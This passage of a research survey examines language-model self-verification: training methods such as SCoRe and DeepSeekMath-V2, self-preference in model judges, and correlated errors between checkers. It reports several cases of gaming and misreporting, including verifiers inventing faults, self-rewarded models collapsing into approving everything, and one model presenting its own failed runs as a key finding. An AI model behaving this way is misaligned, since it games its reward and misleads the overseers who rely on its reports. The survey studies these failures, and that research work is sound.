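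- A model can do well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, without learning to correct anything.

Reinforcement learning addresses the first cause. The model produces its own attempts, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. SCoRe deals with the second cause by training in two stages. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so the reward can rise only through better revisions. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards and the second gets a bonus of

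α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Correcting a mistake earns α, spoiling a right answer costs α, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra.

After this training, accuracy on MATH rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. On the HumanEval programming problems, a related model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, improved from 52.4% to 64.6%, a gain of 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 before training.

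On MATH, SCoRe training improved revision mostly by making the model spoil fewer right answers. Before training, the model corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and spoiled a right one on 15.8%. After training, these figures were 5.8% and 1.4%. The drop in spoiled answers accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points by which training improved the net effect of revision. On HumanEval, however, training also raised the share of problems the model fixed from 7.9% to 15.2%.

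Once trained, the model needs no outside feedback, but its rewards during training came from known correct answers in mathematics and test cases in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of revision, so the results don't show whether further rounds would help.

### Rewarding honest assessment of proofs

A known right answer is of little use for scoring a proof, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by invalid steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and judge them. They began with a separate verifier. When the proof-writing model had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

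To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and generated proofs for them. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete proof got 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The verifier had to describe any faults and predict the score. If the experts' score was s and the prediction was s′, the reward for a properly formatted response was

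1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier can get this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while reporting faults that don't exist, much as GPT-4 invented links between points when it checked graph colourings. The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques, and used the ratings to train a second verifier, which they call a meta-verifier. It rates, from 0 to 1, whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the first verifier's reward by this rating, so that inventing faults reduced the reward.

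With this change, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied the quality ratings, so they are not independent evidence that the critiques improved.

The researchers then trained the proof writer to assess itself. It wrote a proof followed by a critique with a score, and the verifier judged both. For a properly formatted response the reward was

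0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score, and m is the rating of its critique. If the critique gets full marks (m = 1), the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof has failed than for claiming that it succeeded, but a much higher one for a correct proof. It therefore gets the most reward by finding and fixing faults before it finishes. But because the reward measures agreement with the verifier, the model can also learn to miss the errors that the verifier misses.

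As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, and the researchers automated the scoring. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and further checks tested whether the faults they reported were real. Each proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed critiques, or a 1 if no critique identified a real fault. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic scores replaced the experts' scores entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

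For the hardest problems, the final model wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, then revised the best proofs until one passed 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

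The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence that the model can check itself, but it comes from only 24 problems, and the model used a very large amount of computation on each. Repeated checks remove errors that the model sometimes notices, but a flaw that it never notices will pass all 64.

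Other results in the paper depend on scores from the system's own verifier. It graded the model's single attempts at 91 in-house problems and its revised proofs of 31 problems from the IMO's 2024 shortlist. Scores for the revised proofs rose with more rounds of revision, but the model had learned from verifiers of the same family, so some of the rise could reflect a better fit to the verifier's standards.

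Tests with expert verdicts on individual proofs measure a verifier more directly. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, accepted 27% of the invalid proofs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62%. They also trained a smaller model on about 2,000 expert annotations and accepted a proof only if it passed eight separate checks. On another set of proofs, this verifier clearly outperformed GPT-5.5.

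Results from *QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs for open problems, look much better. Its GPT-5.5 verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. But Kong and colleagues selected plausible proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts had disagreed, while *QED* checked whatever its own proof writer produced. The *QED* figures also don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so they don't give a false rejection rate.

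### Solving and judging as separate skills

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to solve problems also makes it better at recognizing right answers. They used three small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own answers were right. They trained the second copy on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so that it couldn't earn a high reward by always giving the same verdict.

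They then had the models judge solutions written by a different model. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to solve problems did little to improve the smallest model's judgment and made the middle-sized model's judgment worse. In the largest model, though, it helped almost as much as training to judge. Solving and judging may therefore be less separate in larger models, but the researchers didn't test any above 7 billion parameters.

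Training to judge also taught the models to solve problems. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% after training only to judge and 38.9% after training only to solve. The version trained to judge used about a quarter as much text per answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned when a check was useful and so made fewer unnecessary ones.

The smallest model made modest gains when it used its better judgment to choose among its own answers. Adding its verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy on MATH from 55.2% to 56.4%. On Minerva, another benchmark, the untrained model's verdicts lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 10.7%, while the trained model's verdicts left accuracy unchanged. The experiments covered only mathematics, so they don't show whether the same training would help with plans.

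This training can work only if the model has some internal signal that distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They asked it 7,227 trivia questions, showed it each of its answers, and had it judge the answer and then answer again. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Revision raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

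The researchers also recorded the numbers that the model computes internally at the line break after its answer, before it reaches the request to check. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict which wrong answers the model would reject. Given one wrong answer that the model rejected and one that it accepted, the classifier identified the rejected one 95.8% of the time. Predictions from the model's stated confidence and the probabilities of its words were right 71.5% of the time.

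Another experiment suggested that the model uses this signal. Scrambling the answer in the prompt almost eliminated the model's ability to detect errors, and restoring only the internal numbers at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability.

Predicting which mistakes the model can fix is harder. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Its stated confidence barely predicted which changes would succeed. The internal signal was slightly better. Given one successful and one failed correction, it ranked the successful one higher 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

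The classifier scores high at predicting the model's verdict, which is often wrong, so its score doesn't show that the model has hidden information about the 68% of errors it accepts. Trivia is also very different from formal output, because a one-line answer has no steps to check.

### How much outside information training needs

None of these methods consults an outside checker when someone uses the model. All of them depended on outside information during development.

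| Method | Outside information during development | What scored the results |
|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and colleagues | The rules of each domain and solved plans; for the best Blocksworld score, also eight worked critiques | VAL |
| Kumar and colleagues | Known answers and test cases | Known answers and test cases |
| Shao and colleagues | Experts' scores for proofs and critiques | Experts for the competitions; the system's own verifier for the in-house and shortlist problems |
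| Chen and colleagues | Known answers | Known answers |

The planning method depends least on an outside checker. The researchers used a validator to make sure that the verdicts in the eight worked critiques were right, so the 89.3% in Blocksworld did involve one. But removing those critiques lowered the score by only 0.2 points in the later test. Like VAL, the model still depends on the rules being correct.

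The training methods use the outside information to set the reward. *FABSVer* (2026), another paper on self-verification, describes the usual approach as training a model to solve problems and verify solutions at the same time, with known answers determining both rewards. This training requires problems whose answers are already known, but the trained model can then attempt new ones.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, reasoned that a model can often locate its error if it sees a correct written solution, so they trained it to give the same criticism without seeing one. Qwen3-8B, a later Qwen model, scored 1.5% without checking, 2.1% with untrained self-checking, and 21.0% with the trained verifier on science questions it had failed in every earlier attempt. They also tried rewarding critiques as DeepSeek did, using GPT-5.2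 as the meta-verifier, but this had little effect. DeepSeek's method may therefore depend on its specially trained meta-verifier or on a larger model.

Wu and Raghunathan also ran a version in which the model never saw a written solution and learned from its own criticism. After 20 rounds of revision, it solved 39.4% of hard mathematics problems, compared with 30.4% after ordinary training and 43.3% with the trained verifier. Known final answers still determined the reward.

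In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model's own verdicts are the only reward. They trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions such as using exactly three bullet points, and rewarded it when it approved its own responses. The real success rate, measured by a rule-based program that played no part in the training, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

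This happens because the model uses the same parameters to write and to judge. The model can increase its reward by following instructions better or by judging more leniently, and training doesn't distinguish between the two. Eventually the model approves nearly everything, which the researchers call "always-yes collapse", and its false acceptance rate is close to 100%.

When the judge was a frozen copy of the original model, the success rate neither collapsed nor improved, ending at 73.8% after 200 steps. Using OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models as separate judges raised it to between 82% and 84% in the same number of steps.

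Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding examples with known verdicts, which again came from outside the model, and a penalty for approving parts of responses that had failed overall. The best version of self-judgment reached 77.0%, but it ran for only 100 steps, so the comparison with the separate judges is not exact.

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn from its own answers without labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies training in which a model answers each question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. The votes are sometimes wrong, but each update combines many questions, so the errors partly cancel out. This training stayed close to training with verified answers. On new problems where the model's majority answer had been wrong, the model sometimes came to favor the right answer. This happened about three times as often as repeated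 sampling alone would produce.

Training with verified answers still produced better final results than training with majority votes, which mainly made the model's single answers more consistent. A simple majority vote also cannot supply the reward for plans, programs or proofs because, like graph colourings, they can be correct in many ways.

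## The view that a separate model should do the checking

In experiments by Dash and colleagues, a model got worse when it was trained with its own verdicts as the reward, and better when the verdicts came from another family of models. Advocates of separate checkers argue from such results that a builder and a checker that learned from similar data in similar ways will tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a model that has learned a false rule about probability may use it in a proof, then accept the faulty step when checking the proof because the step follows the same rule.

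A second language model is appealing as a checker because it needs no formal rules. It can read a travel itinerary or a proof in ordinary English, for which there is no program like VAL. How much it helps depends on how much its mistakes differ from the first model's.

### Three ways to pair a builder and a checker

Lu and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- A model checks its own answers.
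- A model checks answers from other models in its family, such as a large Llama 3 model judging a small one.
- A model checks answers from another family, such as a Llama 3 model judging Qwen3.

The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks covered logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, and factual knowledge. Each checker received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt presented every answer as a student's, even when the checker had written it.

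The verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Training had a similar effect. The researchers compared Qwen3 models before and after the training stage that teaches them to reason. This stage raised their accuracy as builders by 35.4% on average. It also made them accept more of their own wrong answers, but their gains from checking answers from other model families grew substantially.

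To test whether similarity itself matters, Lu and colleagues converted solutions from 12 of the smaller models into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and measured how close two models' embeddings were on the same problems. The checker accepted more wrong answers when the embeddings were closer, both within and across families. Across families, the verifier gain also fell significantly as similarity increased, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

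The researchers repeated the analysis with another measure of likeness, the probability that the checker would have written the builder's text. As likeness rose, false acceptances again rose in both kinds of pair, and the gain again fell in pairs from different families but not in pairs from the same family.

### Other explanations for the gap

Part of the difference in gain would appear even if no checker were lenient towards its own work. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. The verifier gain is then about 12 points for a builder that is right 80% of the time and 25 points for one that is right half the time, because the weaker builder makes more mistakes that the checker can remove. A strong model that checks itself is always paired with a strong builder, while the average across families includes many weak builders.

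This arithmetic doesn't explain the higher false acceptance rates, but problem difficulty might. A strong builder tends to fail on hard problems, where its mistakes may be difficult for any checker to see. The cleanest test would be to give different checkers the same wrong answers. The averages for the three arrangements don't come from such a test, since each covers a different set of builders.

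Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain so little from checking themselves because they may already have checked their answers while writing them. They searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

A model that fixes mistakes as it writes could have a higher measured false acceptance rate when it later checks its own answers. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes and can recognize 60 of them. If it writes its answers without checking, a later self-check catches those 60 and accepts the other 40, a false acceptance rate of 40%. If it fixes the 60 while writing, the later check covers only the remaining 40 and accepts them all, a rate of 100%. The model's judgment is the same in both cases, and 40 mistakes get through either way.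 A model from another family might still catch some of those 40.

The keyword counts fit this explanation, but they come from only four families. A word like "wait" also doesn't prove that a useful check followed.

The families weren't entirely separate, either. Every DeepSeek model in the study was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its larger R1 model, yet the study counted DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 as different families. In the comparisons that included models before their final training, it also counted the versions of one model before and after that training as different families. Gains between unrelated models may be larger than these averages.

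Changing the checker helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions about science or general knowledge. A checker can test a completed Sudoku against the rules, but to judge a factual answer it usually needs the same knowledge as the model that wrote it, so a second model helps with factual questions only if it knows something the first one doesn't.

### Do models favor their own work?

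A model that checks its own work might repeat its original mistakes and also rate the work too highly. Researchers call the second problem self-preference, and they have looked for it mostly in tasks where models rank or compare answers.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models judged answers to medical questions. Every model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The quality of the answers, their order, the medical specialty and explicit knowledge of which model wrote each answer didn't account for the effect.

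Apart from any favoritism, a model may rate its own answers highly because the same learned error affects both its answer and its check. If it has learned to associate an illness with the wrong drug, it will recommend that drug and then give a high rating to any answer that recommends it, even one written by another model or a person. Either way, a wrong recommendation passes the check.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models as judges, measures self-preference by comparing a judge with people and with six control judges. It calculates how much more often the judge prefers a related model's responses than people do, then subtracts the same difference for the control judges. For example, if people prefer those responses 50% of the time, the judge 62% and the control judges 55%, the self-preference is 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. Self-preference was positive for most pairs of judge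 and related model. Judges also tended to prefer longer responses more than people did, so a model that writes at length can do well with judges unrelated to it.

Other results vary more from model to model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favored their own work, nine marked it down, and three showed no clear bias. Bias scores ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that is too hard on itself would also be a bad checker, because it would reject a lot of correct work.

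A model can also misjudge its own work when it isn't comparing it with anyone else's. The research group Epoch AI tested six newer models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a clear failure of self-checking in an earlier round of the project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

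### Proofs as a test of self-preference

Formal proofs allow a cleaner test because a program can decide which ones are valid. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models check 300 short proofs in a simple logical language whose rules were in the prompt. Half of the proofs were correct. A theorem prover wrote 38 of the 300, and errors were later added to some of these. Four language models wrote the rest. To get full credit for rejecting a proof, a model also had to identify its first error.

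Two of the models that wrote proofs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, also checked proofs well enough for a useful comparison. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Checker | Gemini's proofs | o3's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 89 |
| o3 | 92 | 81 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that there is no compelling evidence of self-evaluation bias. Gemini checked its own proofs about as accurately as the others, and o3 was less accurate on its own. But a model that too readily accepted its own mistakes would also be less accurate on its own proofs, so o3's result doesn't count against bias.

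False acceptance rates are more informative. Gemini accepted its own invalid proofs 10 percentage points less often than it accepted o3's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But o3 accepted its own invalid proofs 33 points more often than Gemini's. With so few proofs, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which is just short of the usual standard for significance.

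The experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of 33 points, which would matter a great deal. If a builder is right 40% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of its right outputs, raising the checker's false acceptance rate from 20% to 53% would lower the share of accepted outputs that are right from 75% to about 53%. The table also slightly supports using a separate checker, since neither model judged its own proofs more accurately than the other model did, although the difference for Gemini's proofs was only one point.

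*QEDBENCH* (2026) provides better evidence against a large bias. It compares models' grades for university-level proofs with those of human experts, and estimates how much extra credit a model gave to proofs from its own family after controlling for the experts' grade, the judge's general strictness and the difficulty of the proof. The effect was negligible compared with the judges' leniency in particular areas of mathematics, so a judge can be poor at checking proofs without being biased towards its own family.

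### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different things. A model that moves its own answer up one place in a ranking hasn't necessarily accepted a wrong answer, since its answer and the one it displaced might both be right or both be wrong. Ranking forces a choice even between answers of nearly equal quality, so a preference for a certain style or length can affect the order. A proof checker judges one proof at a time, and the rules determine which verdict is correct.

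Judges also make more mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves, where their own answers tend to be wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates this effect from self-preference by using equally able models as a baseline. If a judge rates another model's wrong answers as highly as its own, the cause is probably poor judgment rather than self-preference.

On MATH500, which consists of competition problems, this adjustment removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average. Self-preference ended at or below zero in five of the 11 models, although Qwen2.5-72B still had a preference of 20.0%, down from 54.1%. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, a strong preference remained and was statistically significant in seven of the 11 models.

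A plausible reason for the difference is that a judge can find a slip by redoing a calculation, but checking again won't correct a false fact it has learned. This would also fit the small gains that Lu and colleagues found on factual questions. Medical answers depend heavily on learned facts. The proofs that Arkoudas and Batzoglou used were abstract, and the prompt supplied every rule needed to check them, so there was little for a model's prior beliefs to distort.

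Their study also shows that models often wrote proofs containing an invalid step that they rejected when they saw the same inference on its own. They could recognize the error but didn't apply that ability in the middle of a long proof.

The same model may be a good enough checker for errors of this kind if it sees the work in a different form, for example one step at a time or, when it reads a formal text, without the original request. A separate model matters more for errors that come from what a model has learned, because presenting the work differently won't remove them.

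### How independent are different models?

Engineers faced a similar question long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the result that most versions produced. If the versions failed independently, two would rarely fail on the same input.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases.

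The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Although the programmers had worked separately, some had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that affected the same difficult inputs.

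Language models have more in common than those students did. Developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods, and sometimes train one model on another's output.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the likeness of models' mistakes in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. In a simplified form it is

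(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 83%, the measure is about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means complete agreement. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

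Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. They also found that models' mistakes tended to become more alike as the models became more capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more direct measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The study covered 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another, and 20 in a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models with shared characteristics had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, especially when both models in a pair were accurate.

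Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on one leaderboard, and they gave the same answer to 99.87% of those questions. The researchers who compared them knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Shared errors limit voting as well. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one.

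These results concern answers to questions, so they apply only indirectly to verdicts on formal outputs. They apply most clearly to a checker that solves the problem itself and accepts the builder's answer if the two match. Suppose the checker also gets half of the builder's missed questions wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the checker accepts 30% of the builder's wrong answers. If they give the same wrong answer on 87% of those questions, it accepts about 44%.

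Plans, programs and proofs can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models will less often make exactly the same mistake. A checker's verdicts still aren't necessarily independent, because different mistakes can cluster on the same hard cases, as they did in the interceptor programs. A checker can also miss a mistake that it wouldn't have made itself.

### What a second checker adds

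Suppose a system accepts an output only if two checkers both approve it, and each passes 20% of wrong outputs. If their mistakes are independent, both pass a wrong output with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their mistakes are correlated, the figure is higher. For two checkers with the same false acceptance rate F, it is

F² + ρF(1 − F)

where ρ is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong outputs. It is 0 when the verdicts are independent and 1 when they are always the same. With F = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the joint rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. That is three times the rate for independent checkers.

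The table also shows the effect on a builder that is right 40% of the time. Each checker accepts 90% of the right outputs, and the same correlation applies to the checkers' verdicts on those outputs.

| Correlation | Wrong outputs that both accept (%) | Right outputs that both accept (%) | Accuracy of accepted outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 81.0 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 83.3 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 85.5 | 83 |
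| 0.75 | 16 | 87.8 | 79 |
| 1 | 20 | 90.0 | 75 |

A single checker has an accuracy of 75%. Adding a second, independent checker raises this by 18 points, but adding one that has a correlation of 0.5 with the first raises it by only about 8. In both cases, the system also rejects more correct outputs than a single checker would.

Adding more checkers may not close the gap. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because about 11% of wrong outputs get past every checker, while each checker independently accepts 10% of the others. Two such checkers would both accept about 12% of wrong outputs. With ten checkers, or a hundred, the share accepted by all of them would still be about 11%. Ten fully independent checkers, each with the original 20% rate, would all accept about one wrong output in ten million.

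The correlation between the two checkers' errors depends on the task and the builder as well as on the checkers, so developers have to measure it. They can collect wrong outputs from the builder they intend to use, have both checkers judge them, and count how many pass both. That count is more informative than the two separate error rates or which companies made the models.

When an output must pass two checkers, the pair never accepts more wrong outputs than the stricter checker would alone. If one checker is a sound verifier, no output that breaks its rules can pass, whatever mistakes the other makes. A second language model is then useful for catching faults that those rules don't cover.

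## Do stronger models still need an outside checker?

Most of the evidence against self-critique comes from tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Advocates of sound verifiers think those models' failures show a lasting limit, while advocates of training expect better models to overcome them. Newer results seem to support both sides, partly because researchers measure different things when they test self-correction.

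### Better at building, better at checking, less to gain

Self-checking increases the accuracy of a model's outputs, but this gain can shrink even as the model becomes more accurate at both producing and checking them. The table compares two hypothetical models that check their own outputs.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a checker | 40% | 90% |
| Right outputs accepted | 80% | 95% |
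| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 30% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 68% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy of accepted outputs | 57% | 97% |
| Verifier gain | 17 points | 7 points |

The newer model gains less because it had only 10 points left to gain. Its own check cuts its error rate by about two-thirds, from 10% to 3.4%, while the older model's check cuts that model's error rate by less than a third. So a small gain doesn't prove that a model checks itself badly.

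Real models follow a similar pattern. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which a model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Another used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level problems. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of changed answers.

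| Model and task | First answers right (%) | Right after revision (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 65.0 | 50 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral Large, HLE | 9.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2 | 35.4 | 16 | 27 |

On SAT, Gemini corrected all of its mistakes and gained 3 points, a tenth of what Mistral Large gained by correcting half of its own. On HLE, Gemini changed more than a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones, and its score rose only slightly.

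A model can check a SAT answer one clause at a time, but it has no such procedure for an expert question. On a third benchmark, self-correction also helped more on the kinds of problem that two other models had rated as easy to verify. This supports the old hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one, at least for tasks with explicit rules and models that apply them reliably.

### Stronger builders make less visible mistakes

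As a model improves, the mistakes that are easiest to catch disappear first. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong math answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake to a plausible conclusion.

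Models that solved more problems were generally better checkers, so progress has opposing effects on the false acceptance rate. On hard mathematics problems, however, better solvers were barely better checkers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, levelled off at about 65%.

An outside model isn't always a useful checker. When strong models produced the work, GPT-4o was little more helpful as a checker than Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed most of the errors.

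*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder for them to repair. A DeepSeek model that solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems repaired 5 of its 30 mistakes (17%), while GPT-3.5 repaired 27% of its 168. With only 30 mistakes, DeepSeek's true repair rate could be from 6% to 35%, so this comparison is weak evidence for the idea.

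### Finding the wrong step

A model's ability to locate its mistakes depends on how it writes. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, introduced a method called Thought-ICS, which works as follows:

1. The model writes one complete reasoning step at a time until it reaches an answer.
2. The model, or an oracle that knows the right answer, judges whether the answer is correct. If so, the loop ends.
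3. The model reads its numbered steps and names the first wrong one. If it finds none, the loop ends.
4. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what remains.

The researchers tested eight open models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and common sense. When the oracle judged the answers, accuracy rose by 20 to 40 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. An oracle also accepts lucky guesses, but these don't explain the whole gain, because new attempts succeeded two to four times as often when the model had cut its reasoning before the first real error. Three other models determined where that error was, and all three agreed in only 51% of cases. Larger models located errors more precisely, which weakens the earlier finding that models cannot find their own mistakes.

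The models' weak point was still deciding whether an answer contained a mistake. When they judged their own answers, they flagged 68.3% of the wrong ones but also 33.1% of the right ones. The loop then corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong answers but made 10.9% of the initially right ones wrong. At these rates, the loop improves accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of a model's first answers are right, and these models averaged about 52%.

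To repair a wrong answer, the model must correctly reject it, cut it in the right place and then solve a problem it has already failed, whereas it can spoil a right answer just by rejecting it and getting the new attempt wrong. Right answers that the model recognizes also leave the loop immediately, so the right answers that remain are increasingly ones it misjudges. Taking nine verdicts instead of one didn't help, whether the system rejected an answer after one negative verdict, a majority or all nine.

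The way the loop ended was a better guide:

| How the loop ended | Right first answers spoiled (%) | Wrong first answers repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepted its answer | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| The model rejected its answer but found no wrong step | 51.3 | 2.0 |
| The rounds ran out | 77.4 | 5.4 |

Samanta and colleagues therefore had the system return the first answer in the last two cases. With that rule, self-correction produced a net gain in nearly every round. They chose the rule after seeing which endings made the results worse, so a fairer test would use new problems.

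### Do reasoning models still benefit?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. This often includes checking, so a separate round of self-critique may add little.

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Tie, Yuan and colleagues used CorrectBench to compare 11 correction methods on common sense, mathematics and programming. Ordinary models often improved, while reasoning models made only marginal gains. The result for reasoning models rests mainly on DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers count as a reasoning model because it learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. But QwQ-32B, a more typical reasoning model, improved considerably on most of the benchmarks.

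In CorrectBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones when it checked itself by writing and answering questions about its response. With a method that also consults outside sources, it repaired 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. At these rates, self-checking stops helping once about 84% of a model's first answers are right, while checking with outside sources helps until about 91% are right. Outside evidence can therefore still help a model that is too accurate to gain from self-checking.

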